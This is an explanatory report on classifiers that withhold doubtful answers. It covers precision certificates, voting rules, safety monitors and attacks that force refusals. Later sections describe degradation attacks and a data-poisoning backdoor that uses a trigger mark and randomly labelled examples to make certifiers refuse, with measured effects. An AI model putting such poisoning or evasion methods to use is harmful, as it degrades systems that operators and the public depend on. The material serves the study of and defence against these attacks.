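|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 83% | 79% | 41% | 17% | 9% | 92% |
| Moderation | 89% | 100% | 91% | 97% | 85% | 99% |
| Skin lesions | 86% | 100% | 72% | 52% | 46% | 96% |
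| Film recommendations | 76% | 65% | 47% | 32% | 4% | 84% |

For tool calls, raising precision from 83 to 90 per cent required refusing more than four calls in five, whereas an ideal classifier would refuse fewer than one in ten. The moderation filter and the skin lesion classifier had similar accuracy, but at the 90 per cent target the filter kept almost all of its coverage while the lesion classifier lost about half. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many inputs a classifier can answer at a strict target.

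Part of the shortfall comes from the small amount of data, not the confidence score. There were only 753 tool-call examples and 1,003 lesion examples, compared with 8,000 for each of the other two tasks. The effect is clearest at the 80 per cent target. The tool-calling model already exceeded this target without refusing anything, but the researchers could certify only 79 per cent coverage.

Using separate groups can raise or lower coverage. At the 80 per cent target, dividing the films into two groups raised certified coverage from 65 to 79 per cent, because each group could have its own cut-off. With all 18 genres separate, most groups had too few examples and coverage fell to 47 per cent.

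Each task used a single trained model, so another model could give quite different figures. The moderation test covered only comments that the filter had already labelled toxic. These came from a collection that the researchers had put together so that about half the comments were toxic. A real forum would probably have far fewer toxic comments, so a larger share of the filter's decisions to block would be wrong.

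### Choosing which groups to merge

An operator with too few examples can merge groups and certify them together. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, choosing mergers using each group's true error rate and share of the inputs raised certified coverage by an average of 15.7 percentage points over a simple method. That method ranks the groups by estimated reliability and merges neighbours into sets of similar size. The gain shrank to 0.5 points when the researchers had to estimate those values from data. A planner that searches through many possible mergers tends to pick one that looks good by chance.

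The remedy is to use half of the planning data to construct eight candidate mergers and the other half to choose between them. This raised coverage by 6.0 points over the simple method, but by an average of only 2.1 points over an even simpler one, which puts the groups in random order before merging them into sets of similar size. The median gain over the random-order method was zero, with 548 wins, 433 losses and 359 ties. The estimated order of reliability was usually worse than a random one.

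The operator can also divide the allowance for false certificates unequally, giving more to groups whose result is in doubt than to those that will pass easily or have no realistic chance of passing. With estimated error rates, this added 1.1 points of coverage on average without weakening the guarantee.

Merging groups also brings back the problem that separate certificates were meant to solve, because the combined results can hide an unreliable group's errors behind a reliable group's successes. In a test on requests to a digital assistant, Priye and colleagues allowed mergers only within 18 named scenarios, and certified coverage fell by 17 to 25 points. On average, at least 12 of the 18 scenarios had no requests that the assistant could answer under a certificate. Priye and colleagues advise against merging groups whose differences matter legally or for fairness.

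### Certificates after a change in the data

A certificate applies only to inputs like those in the test sample. Priye and colleagues examined two ways this condition can fail, using classifiers that sort users' requests by intent, with a target precision of 90 per cent.

The first test raised the share of requests that fit none of the known intents to 30 per cent, and the certified classifier's precision fell to 75.3 per cent. Reweighting the old examples to match the new share restored precision to 93.5 per cent, with a coverage of 45.5 per cent, if the operator knew that share exactly. When the operator had to estimate the change, coverage was higher, at 68.7 per cent, but precision was only 86.7 per cent, below the target.

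In the second test, the requests looked the same as before, but some confident answers that had been right became wrong. This might happen if a bank changed its rules, so that the same question now needed a different answer. Reweighting cannot help, because the inputs have not changed. When 5 per cent of these answers became wrong, new labels restored precision to 91.3 per cent and reduced coverage to 51.7 per cent. At 10 per cent, the classifier could not be certified, presumably because this change alone produced as many errors as the certificate allowed.

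Checking a sample of answers after deployment can miss such a change for a long time. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that obtained correct labels for 5 per cent of requests. When 2.5 per cent of the confident answers had become wrong, the monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 checks, or about 40,000 requests, only 11.3 per cent of the time.

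## Combining classifiers, monitors and fallbacks

A classifier that makes too many errors to be certified may still be useful as part of a larger system. The designer can run several classifiers on the same input and combine their answers by a voting rule, or add a monitor, such as the safety wrapper described earlier, that withholds suspect answers. Either method can make the system safer, but it usually reduces availability and always requires more computation.

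### Voting rules

Suppose a train uses camera-based detectors to look for hazards on the track. Each detector misses 5 per cent of hazards, which reduces safety, and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of clear scenes, which stops the train needlessly and reduces availability. Assume for now that the detectors' errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another.

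If the system raises an alarm when either of two detectors does, it misses a hazard only when both miss it, and the probability of that is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. But it stays silent on a clear scene only when both detectors do, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so false alarms rise to 19 per cent. With three detectors and a majority vote, the system misses a hazard when two or three of them do: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. The other entries follow in the same way:

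| Rule | Hazards missed | Hazards referred | False alarms on clear scenes | Clear scenes referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | – | 10% | – |
| Two detectors, alarm if either does | 0.25% | – | 19% | – |
| Two detectors, alarm only if both do | 9.75% | – | 1% | – |
| Three detectors, majority vote | 0.725% | – | 2.8% | – |
| Two detectors, refer disagreements | 0.25% | 9.5% | 1% | 18% |

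When two detectors must always give an answer, the voting rule can only trade one kind of error for the other. A majority vote among three makes both kinds of error less frequent than with a single detector, and would do so for any independent detectors with error rates below 50 per cent.

The best rule also depends on how common hazards are. If 20 scenes in every 1,000 contain one, the majority vote produces about 27 false alarms per 1,000 scenes and the "either" rule about 186. The "either" rule also catches one more hazard in roughly every 10,500 scenes, so it is the better choice only if a missed hazard is at least 1,700 times as bad as a false alarm.

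If a person decides whenever the two detectors disagree, stopping the train every time gives the same results as letting either detector raise the alarm, and never stopping it gives the same results as requiring both to agree. The person therefore adds something only by telling hazards from clear scenes. This may be hard to keep up, because 178 of every 1,000 scenes are referred and only about two of those contain a hazard.

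### One-out-of-two and two-out-of-three

Engineers use the same arithmetic for the sensors that shut down chemical plants and power stations. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, the plant shuts down if either of two sensors detects danger. This protects well against a dead sensor, but a false alarm from either sensor can stop the plant. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the plant shuts down only if at least two of three sensors detect danger, so one faulty sensor can neither prevent a necessary shutdown nor cause a false one. The plant can keep running safely while someone replaces the faulty sensor.

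A pressure sensor typically fails because something in it has broken, and engineers can find the fault by testing it, but a classifier fails on some inputs even when nothing is broken. A second classifier with similar training may well fail on the same inputs.

### Shared errors

Suppose that a fifth of each detector's errors are shared. Every detector then misses the same 1 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm on the same 2 per cent of clear scenes. The remaining errors are independent, and each detector's overall error rates are unchanged:

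| Rule | Hazards missed, independent errors | Hazards missed, some shared | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, some shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either of two does | 0.25% | 1.2% | 19% | 17.3% |
| Alarm only if both do | 9.75% | 8.8% | 1% | 2.7% |
| Majority of three | 0.725% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Refer disagreements between two | 0.25% | 1.2% | 1% | 2.7% |

The "either" rule, chosen to catch hazards, misses more than four times as many, and the "both" rule, chosen to limit false alarms, raises more than twice as many. Extra detectors don't solve this, because even ten would all miss the same 1 per cent of hazards. Referrals fall from 9.5 to 7.7 per cent of hazards and from 18 to 14.7 per cent of clear scenes, so an operator who watched only the number of disagreements might conclude that the system had improved.

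Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), measure shared errors as the proportion of inputs that every classifier gets wrong. They trained a decision tree and a logistic regression to tell normal from abnormal behaviour in three sets of monitoring data, and withheld any answer to which the classifier assigned a probability below 0.8. The tree gave a wrong answer on 10.4 per cent of inputs and the logistic regression on 8.4 per cent. If these errors had been independent, both classifiers would have been wrong on about 0.8 per cent of inputs, but both were wrong on about 6 per cent. One likely reason is that the researchers left some kinds of attack and failure out of the training data, so neither classifier was trained on them.

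### Choosing a rule for object detection

An object detector finds the things in a picture and draws a box around each. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) combined several detectors under three rules. The affirmative rule keeps an object if any detector finds it, the consensus rule if at least half do, and the unanimous rule only if all do. The pictures came from one town in a driving simulator.

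The researchers calculated how often all the models in a combination were wrong about the same object, counting both missed objects and false detections. No voting rule can correct such an error. One YOLO model alone was wrong on 19 per cent of objects. When it was combined with two other YOLO models, all three were still wrong on 13 per cent. For three models with quite different designs, the figure was 5 per cent.

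They scored the combined output by mean average precision, a standard measure between 0 and 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. Starting with one YOLO model, they added other designs in a fixed order:

| Number of models | Affirmative | Consensus | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
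| 5 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

The gain is smaller when compared with the best single model, RetinaNet, which scored 0.588. Among all 35 combinations of three models from a pool of seven, the highest score under any rule was 0.593, only 0.005 higher.

Nagao and Machida recommend the affirmative or consensus rule when at least one model is usually right about each object, and the unanimous rule when all of them usually are. Their results support the first recommendation but not the second. The affirmative rule scored highest for 31 of the 35 combinations, and the consensus rule for the other four. The unanimous rule was not the best even for the three models that were most often right together, which scored 0.485 under it and 0.585 under the affirmative rule. Combinations with more agreement tended to score higher under the unanimous rule than other combinations, but this is no reason to prefer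 that rule for them.

A designer could still choose unanimity because false alarms do great harm. Mean average precision cannot show whether that choice is justified, since it does not account for the harm of a missed pedestrian or a needless stop. The designer would have to count the two errors separately, as in the hazard example.

Different viewpoints were less useful than different models. When the researchers gave one YOLO model pictures from five cameras instead of one, the share of objects it got right from at least one camera rose from 81 to 90 per cent. But a correct answer from one camera helps only if the voting rule can pick it out, and the score fell from 0.522 to 0.387 or lower under every rule because the model was much less accurate with the outer cameras.

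### Weighted votes

Three voters choosing between two answers always produce a majority, but with more answers they may not. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) combines three networks that read traffic signs. Under its majority rule, an answer needs more than half of the votes, so the system abstains, giving no output, if the networks name three different signs.

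It also doesn't account for how dangerous each network's mistakes are. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 could make a car drive too fast, while confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing still warns the driver to take care. Gao and colleagues score the risk of each mistake as its probability multiplied by its severity, and give more weight to networks whose mistakes carry less risk.

Weights have little effect when three networks each vote for a single label. If one network has more than half of the total weight, its label always wins and the other two votes have no effect. Otherwise, any two networks that agree outvote the third, just as they would without weights. The weights then matter only when all three disagree, and the label from the network with the largest weight is chosen.

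They matter more in a soft vote, which averages the networks' probabilities. Here are three invented readings of a railway signal:

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Network B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Network C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.483 | 0.090 | 0.427 |
| Average with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.089 | 0.536 |

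A majority vote and an equally weighted average both give green. If C has rarely made a dangerous mistake and the designer gives it half the weight, the answer is red.

Gao and colleagues report that weighted soft voting improved accuracy and reduced severe misreadings, and that the three networks combined were also more robust to deliberately altered images than single networks. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to choose the weights, but its choices were not the best available.

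An operator with a cost table may not need safety weights. With the equal-weight average, the earlier signal table gives an expected cost of 43.6 for green and 2.7 for red, so the system stops the train under the expected-cost rule. Safety weights account for severity indirectly, through each network's record, and the system still chooses the most probable label. I would average the probabilities for accuracy and then apply the costs, which also allows the system to hand over to the driver.

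### Turning wrong outputs into omissions

A fail-controlled classifier is one with added components that can withhold its answers. Khokhar and colleagues describe the aim as turning all the wrong answers, and none of the right ones, into omissions.

Their bookkeeping divides the outputs into four groups. In one test, a random forest looked for attacks in network traffic, and a safety wrapper checked both its inputs and its outputs. Per 1,000 inputs, the results were:

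| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output delivered | 752 | 25 | 777 |
| Output withheld | 125 | 98 | 223 |
| Total | 877 | 123 | 1,000 |

The wrapper withheld 98 of the 123 wrong outputs (79 per cent), which measures the gain in safety. It also withheld 125 correct outputs, which are lost availability, so only 44 per cent of the 223 withheld outputs were wrong. In the terms used for selective classifiers, coverage is 78 per cent and selective risk is 25/777, or 3.2 per cent.

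Whether a classifier can safely withhold an answer depends on the system that uses it. Khokhar and colleagues point out that railway components exchange messages at regular intervals, and that the system treats a component as faulty if it sends no messages for many intervals in a row. Withholding answers works well in this arrangement because continued silence leads to a safe stop. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it needs some way to keep operating without the answer.

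### Nine designs

Khokhar and colleagues describe nine ways to build a fail-controlled classifier:

| Design | When it withholds an answer |
|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | The classifier's own internal measure of trust is too low |
| Watchdog timer | The computation takes unusually little or unusually much time |
| Input processor | The input looks damaged or unfamiliar |
| Output processor | The highest probability is too low, or the probabilities are too evenly spread |
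| Safety wrapper | Any of several checks before, during or after classification fails |
| Recovery blocks | None of several classifiers, tried one after another, is confident enough |
| Voting | Fewer than k of n classifiers agree |
| Weighted voting | Too little agreement, with some classifiers counting for more |
| Stacking | A further classifier, which learns to combine the others' answers and trust scores, is unsure |

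They tested all of these except the self-checking classifier, which common software does not support, and the watchdog timer, whose results depend on the hardware. The table shows how a random forest performed with the three simplest designs. The input processor and the wrapper used the same separate model to check inputs:

| Task | Wrong outputs without checks | Design | Wrong outputs delivered | Outputs withheld | Share of withheld outputs that were wrong |
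|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 12.3% | Input processor | 2.6% | 22.2% | 44% |
| | | Output processor | 12.3% | 0.1% | 30% |
| | | Safety wrapper | 2.5% | 22.3% | 44% |
| Leaks in a metro system | 12.6% | Input processor | 0.0% | 12.6% | Over 99% |
| | | Output processor | 12.6% | 0.1% | 7% |
| | | Safety wrapper | 0.0% | 12.6% | 99% |
| Software errors | 6.2% | Input processor | 1.8% | 6.6% | 66% |
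| | | Output processor | 5.6% | 2.9% | 21% |
| | | Safety wrapper | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52% |

On the metro data, checking the input was almost ideal. The output processor, which withheld answers with a probability below 0.8, hardly helped with the first two tasks because the random forest nearly always assigned high probabilities, even to wrong answers. The same cut-off withheld 62 per cent of a logistic regression's answers about network attacks. Operators therefore have to choose the cut-off separately for each classifier.

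More refusals did not always mean fewer errors. The researchers compared six combinations in detail, and the figures here are averages over the three tasks. A logistic regression in a safety wrapper withheld the most answers, 35 per cent, and was right on 62 per cent of inputs and wrong on 2.9 per cent. A decision tree with an input processor withheld only 14 per cent, and was right on 85 per cent and wrong on 1.6 per cent. The same tree with an output processor was right most often, on 90 per cent of inputs, but it withheld nothing and was wrong on 10 per cent.

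Of the designs that combine several classifiers, voting gave the fewest wrong answers overall. Recovery blocks gave about as many right answers as the random forest did without checks. Their results depend on the order of the classifiers, because if the first one rarely withholds an answer, the others are rarely used. Khokhar and colleagues therefore put the more cautious classifiers first. When they ended the sequence with a decision tree that always answers, the system no longer withheld any answers, even on kinds of attack and failure that were missing from its training. Voting withheld 82 to 100 per cent of answers on those inputs.

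Stacking also withheld none of them, but this is less worrying than it sounds because the final classifier had learned that a withheld answer usually indicates something abnormal. It could therefore answer "abnormal" and often be right. On the metro data, its accuracy was nearly perfect. This approach works only when there are two classes, one of which means that something is wrong. On images of food and facial expressions, stacking did not do particularly well.

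The image results show the same trade-off more sharply. In a safety wrapper, AlexNet, an older image network, withheld 45 per cent of its answers and was right on only 49 per cent of images. DenseNet with an input processor withheld 3 per cent and was right on 79 per cent, but wrong on 18 per cent. The 3 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that this input processor withheld at least 83 per cent of the answers on altered images. Those images made up a fifth of the test data, so the withheld answers would come to far more than 3 per cent of the total.

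### A monitor that can be reused

The designs above need separate tuning for each task. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that learns from some tasks to recognise errors in others. It extends the safety wrapper from *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*. For each answer, the monitor calculates up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure, such as how evenly the probabilities are spread, how unusual the input is, and whether other classifiers agree. Another model then uses only these numbers to decide whether to withhold the answer.

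The researchers trained this model for tabular data by running nine classifiers on 26 datasets and recording which of more than 13 million answers were wrong. They then applied it to five other datasets and repeated the experiment with different splits of the data. On a new task, the operator still has to train the classifiers that supply the measures, but not the model that makes the decision.

The monitor did best with a logistic regression that was wrong on 22.63 per cent of the inputs in a network-security dataset. It withheld 22.64 per cent of the classifier's answers, including every wrong one. On pictures of food, it reduced AlexNet's wrong answers from 16.7 to 3.3 per cent of inputs. It helped only slightly with flowers and facial expressions, although the wrappers in the 2025 study had withheld almost 90 per cent of one network's errors on the same collection of faces. A model trained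 on other kinds of picture may be less able to recognise errors on faces, but the two studies also prepared their test images differently.

The monitor did worst with classifiers trained without labels. It at least halved their errors, but many errors remained on data from a simulated power plant's control system. The classifiers used to check them were also trained without labels.

Most of the monitor's information comes from other classifiers. On labelled tabular data, measures of agreement with them accounted for 87 per cent of the final model's feature importance, and the classifier's own probabilities for only 6 per cent. The monitor is therefore similar to a vote, and it can miss an error that all the classifiers share. The near-perfect result for logistic regression may also be partly due to the strength of the checkers, which included random forests and boosted trees. An operator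 should check whether one of these would do better as the main classifier before building a monitor around a weak one.

The extra classifiers also slow the system down. Khokhar and colleagues found that classification took about four times as long with the monitor for labelled tables, and about five times as long with the other two versions. If a classifier needs a tenth of a second to read an image, a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres before the answer arrives. With the image monitor it travels about 15 metres, which leaves the fallback less road in which to act if the monitor withholds the answer.

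## Attacks that make a classifier refuse

If a component withholds doubtful answers, an attacker can try to make it refuse. Someone who cannot make a signal reader report the wrong colour may still be able to make it report none, and then the train stops or the driver has to take over. The lender who labelled unwanted applicants "uncertain" was an operator misusing refusals, whereas here an attacker uses them to harm the operator.

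### Answers that small changes cannot alter

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that changes the classifier's output. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of stickers on a stop sign that make an object detector report a speed limit. One defence is to set a maximum size for such changes and have the classifier answer only if no change up to that size could alter the label. A program called a certifier checks this for each input.

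*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes how a common type of certifier works. It calculates the lowest and highest score each class could reach under any permitted change, and certifies the answer only if the leading class's lowest score is above every other class's highest. Suppose a signal reader's raw scores are 5 for green, 3 for amber and 1 for red. If a permitted change can move each score by at most 0.8, green stays at 4.2 or above and amber at 3.8 or below, so the reader answers green. If the scores can move by 1.2, the two ranges overlap and the reader refuses.

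Exact ranges take too long to compute for large networks, so most certifiers use wider ranges that are quicker to compute. These certifiers never approve an answer that a permitted change could alter, but they also refuse some that no permitted change could.

### Refusals near a boundary

Even an exact certifier has to refuse near every boundary between two labels. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, the right label is green above 0 and red below it, and the classifier knows this. An attacker can move an input by up to 1. The classifier answers an input at 1.5, because every point within 1 of it is green. If the attacker moves the input to 0.6, its label is still green, but some points within 1 of it are red, so the classifier refuses. The attacker can do this to any input up to 2 from the boundary, so only inputs farther away are certain to get an answer.

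Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, call this a degradation attack, and their experiments show that it works against leading certified defences. They argue that any defence based on this check is over-cautious, however exact the certifier, because the check covers every nearby point, including points where no genuine input would lie. If all genuine inputs are more than 1 from the boundary, the point at 0.6 must have started on the green side, and answering green would be safe. Using this fact would require knowing where genuine inputs lie, which is hard to establish for something as varied as photographs.

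The refusal rate on ordinary inputs can be far lower than the rate an attacker could cause. Suppose the green inputs follow a bell curve centred on 3, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier ordinarily refuses the 2.3 per cent that lie within 1 of the boundary. But 15.9 per cent lie within 2 of it, so an attacker could raise the refusal rate about sevenfold without causing any more wrong answers.

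### Triggering the fallback through training data

An attacker can also set up refusals before the classifier is in use. Lorenz and colleagues studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a network learns in training and shows only when an input carries a particular mark. Their backdoor makes certification fail when the mark appears, so the system uses its fallback, whereas most earlier backdoors made the network give a wrong label.

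They considered two kinds of attacker. One controls the network's training and supplies the finished network. The other can only add examples to the training data, which is easier because companies often collect such data from users or the web. The added examples carry the mark but have random labels, so the network never learns a stable answer for marked inputs, and the certifier cannot separate the leading class from the others.

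The table shows results for the second attacker, who added 1 per cent of poisoned examples. Adversarial training includes perturbed images, and provable training also rewards the network for answers that a certifier can approve:

| Task | Training method | Certified by a clean network | Certified by a poisoned network, ordinary images | Certified by a poisoned network, marked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
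| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 87.5% | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| | Adversarial | 92.1% | 91.5% | 15.7% |
| | Provable | 97.3% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 46.7% | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| | Adversarial | 62.5% | 56.4% | 17.5% |
| | Provable | 83.2% | 82.2% | 40.8% |

An operator who tested a poisoned digit network on ordinary images would find almost nothing wrong. With traffic signs, an operator might notice the loss of 6 to 8 points under the first two training methods, but only if they had a clean network for comparison.

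Data poisoning alone reduced the certified share by up to 85 percentage points. An attacker who controlled the training reduced it by up to 95 points, a result the paper's abstract attributes to poisoning 1 per cent of the data. In the 95-point case, the network still read about 98.6 per cent of the marked digits correctly, but the certifier approved none of its answers, so the attack removed the classifier's availability.

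In one setting, the poisoning caused few refusals but many certified wrong answers. With provable training and the largest permitted change, the network certified 93.6 per cent of the marked digits. But the five networks trained this way, each for a different permitted change, read only 8.8 per cent of the marked digits correctly on average, no better than guessing. Even if all the correct readings came from this one network, more than half of its certified answers were wrong. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this kind of training puts so much weight on stable answers that the network gives arbitrary ones. They treat the lost accuracy as unimportant because their goal was to cause refusals, but certified wrong answers are worse than refusals because they never reach the fallback.

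A certificate of this kind shows only that a label is stable. As Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, a classifier that gives every input the same label would always receive one.

Lorenz and colleagues also tried three existing defences against backdoors on a digit network. Two check whether the network favours a particular label, and they found nothing because this backdoor doesn't favour any. The third removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data. Removing three quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of marked images from 15.6 to 38 per cent, still far below the 90.8 per cent for ordinary images.

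Most of these networks had only four or five layers. The researchers also tested a larger one on traffic signs, using three sizes of permitted change. At the largest size, the certifier approved no answers, even for images without the mark. At half that size, it approved 20 per cent of ordinary images and 10 per cent of marked ones, and at the smallest, 50 and 32 per cent. The tests show that the attack is possible, but the percentages can't be carried over to current image models, which are far larger. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) had already shown that poisoning can also weaken a different family of defences, which certify an answer by adding random noise to the input many times.

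### The load on the fallback

Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks into those that keep answering at lower quality and those that stop or use more resources. If the classifier refuses a share a of inputs, the average quality of the system's answers is

(1 − a) × quality of the classifier + a × quality of the fallback.

Suppose the classifier is right 97 per cent of the time when it answers, and a simpler model that handles the inputs it refuses is right 80 per cent of the time. If the classifier refuses 3 per cent of inputs, the system is right 96.5 per cent of the time. If an attacker raises refusals to 66 per cent, the system's accuracy falls to 85.8 per cent, even though each model's own accuracy is unchanged.

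When people are the fallback, the problem is their time. One of the paper's examples is an app store that scans new apps for malware and sends uncertified results to human reviewers. Suppose it receives 10,000 apps a day and refuses at the rates of the poisoned digit network with provable training, which are 2.8 per cent for ordinary inputs and 66.2 per cent for marked ones:

| Apps carrying the mark | Reviews per day |
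|---|---|
| None | 280 |
| 1,000 | 914 |
| 5,000 | 3,450 |

If the reviewers can handle 500 apps a day, the backlog in the last row grows by 2,950 a day, and new apps and security updates wait behind it. The store could give each developer a separate queue, so that an attacker's apps don't delay anyone else's. But Lorenz and colleagues note that an attacker could put the mark in a code library that many apps use. Most of the refused apps would then come from innocent developers.

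They advise designing a fallback that can handle the system's entire load. This is reasonable when the fallback is a driver who takes over from a sign reader, provided the driver is paying attention. For the app store, it would mean employing enough people to review every app, so the classifier would save very little money. They also suggest a guaranteed limit on how often an attacker can force a refusal, which would let the operator plan for a smaller load.

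### Learning where to abstain

A designer can also change where the classifier refuses. Laidlaw and Feizi start with a rule that refuses any input within a chosen distance of the boundary. They measure natural error, the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier misreads or refuses, and adversarial error, the share of inputs that an attacker can change so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. A refusal that an attacker forces doesn't count as an error, because Laidlaw and Feizi assume that it does less harm than a wrong answer.

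Let F(d) be the share of inputs whose distance from the boundary is less than d, counting the distance as negative if the classifier misreads the input. If the classifier refuses within a distance g and the attacker can move inputs by up to e, Laidlaw and Feizi prove that

natural error = F(g) and adversarial error ≤ F(e − g).

A larger g lowers the second at the expense of the first. For the bell curve above, with e = 1, the formulas give the second and third columns here. The last column, which is not part of their framework, is F(g + e), the share of inputs for which an attacker can prevent a correct answer by any means:

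| Refusal distance g | Natural error | Limit on adversarial error | Correct answers an attacker can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 15.9% |

The sum of the two kinds of error is lowest at a distance of 0.5, so a designer who considered only those errors might choose it. If attackers want to stop trains rather than crash them, the best distance is 0, because every increase gives them more inputs they can use. The choice therefore depends on what an attacker would want, as well as on how much harm refusals and errors do.

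Finding the distance to the boundary is slow for a neural network, since the classifier has to search for a successful attack on every input. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore train a single network to classify and abstain together. It has an additional output for abstaining. During training, it receives ordinary images, for which only the right label earns credit, and perturbed images, for which either the right label or abstaining does. In one version, the penalty on a perturbed image is

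−log(probability of the right label + probability of abstaining).

The penalty is 0.11 if these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, but 1.61 if both are 0.1. A weight on this penalty sets the balance between the two kinds of error.

They tested both methods on a collection of small photographs with ten classes. These are some of the results:

| Method | Ordinary images: right | Ordinary images: refused | Ordinary images: wrong | Adversarial error |
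|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Refuses near the boundary, medium distance | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Refuses near the boundary, large distance | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| Joint training, medium weight | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Joint training, high weight | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

At similar levels of adversarial error, joint training gave 1.5 to 3 points more right answers than the distance rule, and fewer wrong ones. The real advantage may be larger, because the researchers tried six attacks on the jointly trained networks and counted an error if any of them succeeded, but tried only one on the distance rule. On handwritten digits, joint training more than halved adversarial error at the same natural error. The jointly trained networks in the table also refused nearly all images of pure noise, although they had not been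 trained on noise.

Both methods refused between 30 and 48 per cent of ordinary photographs, so the protection left many images unclassified even when nobody attacked. The failure of these six attacks also doesn't prove that a network is safe, since a stronger attack might succeed. Joint training rewards the network for refusing perturbed images, so an attacker who wanted refusals could probably cause them easily, though the experiments did not measure this.

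### Relaxed robustness

Some boundaries between labels may not need protection. If an attacker can make a classifier that reads railway signals switch between amber and red, but never to green, the train will still brake. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) lets a classifier answer with a small set of labels when no permitted change to the input can alter the set, even if one could change which label in the set ranks first.

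Suppose the scores for a signal are 4.0 for amber, 3.7 for red and 1.5 for green, and a permitted change can alter the difference between any two scores by at most 1. Amber leads red by only 0.3, so a standard certifier refuses. But red leads green by 2.2, so amber and red remain the top two under any permitted change, and the classifier can answer "amber or red". The designer chooses the maximum number of labels in an answer, and the classifier refuses only if no set of labels up to that size is stable.

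The sizes have to be alternatives, because keeping the top two labels the same can be harder than keeping the top one the same. If the scores are 5.0 for green, 3.0 for amber and 2.8 for red, green is certain to stay first but amber and red could change places, so the answer "green" is stable even though "green or amber" is not.

This version would also allow "green or red" if that set were stable, although that output is of little use to a train. In a stricter version, called affinity robustness, the designer lists the sets of labels that may appear together. The railway could permit only "amber or red" and keep a margin between green and both other colours. This list can be based on how much harm each confusion would do, whereas the hierarchies discussed earlier usually group labels by kind.

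Leino and Fredrikson compared the standard check with both versions on three image collections:

| Images | What the classifier may answer | Refused | Right label in a certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures, 10 types of land use | One label | 20.4% | 74.9% |
| | Up to three labels | 7.3% | 90.8% |
| | Any label grouped with "highway" and "river" | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| | As above, with two types of farmland also grouped | 15.1% | 81.9% |
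| Small photographs, 100 classes | One label | 64.0% | 28.1% |
| | Up to five labels | 56.2% | 36.0% |
| | Labels from one of 20 broader categories | 59.9% | 32.3% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | One label | 63.9% | 22.4% |
| | Up to five labels | 44.7% | 27.7% |

The improvement was largest on the satellite pictures. Many show more than one thing, such as a road through a field, but each has only one official label. The standard classifier refused 39 per cent of the pictures labelled "highway", and the version that can give up to three labels certified 72 per cent of those it refused. Some of its answers, such as "highway or annual crop", described the picture better than the official label did.

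Part of the improvement comes from an easier test, since a set of three labels is more likely than a single label to contain the right one. But training for the easier goal also seems to have helped with certifying single labels. On the photographs with 100 classes, the version allowed up to five labels certified a single label for 5 per cent of those that the standard classifier refused.

The refusal rates are for ordinary images, so they don't directly measure resistance to forced refusals. The line example shows why relaxed robustness should help against forced refusals too. Suppose green covers the points from 0 to 4, amber from 4 to 8 and red from 8 to 12, and an attacker can move inputs by 1. With a margin at both boundaries, the classifier refuses inputs on a third of the line, and the attacker can force refusals on two thirds. If the classifier may answer amber and red together, only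 the boundary at 4 needs a margin, and both shares halve. The attacker can still choose whether an input near 8 gets the answer "amber", "red" or "amber or red", so the designer has to be sure this choice is harmless.

Even the relaxed versions refused about half of the ordinary photographs. Certifiers have changed since 2021, so these rates may not reflect what a designer could achieve now.

### Mistakes in the certifier

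Another way to reduce refusals is to try several certified classifiers in turn and accept the first certified answer, like the recovery blocks described earlier. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* shows that certificates for such a sequence can be false, although they appear to improve the results.

For example, the first classifier in a sequence may fail to certify an image, while the second certifies it as green. After a small permitted change to the image, the first classifier may certify it as amber, so the second is not run. Each certificate is valid for its own classifier, but the sequence's answer has changed from green to amber.

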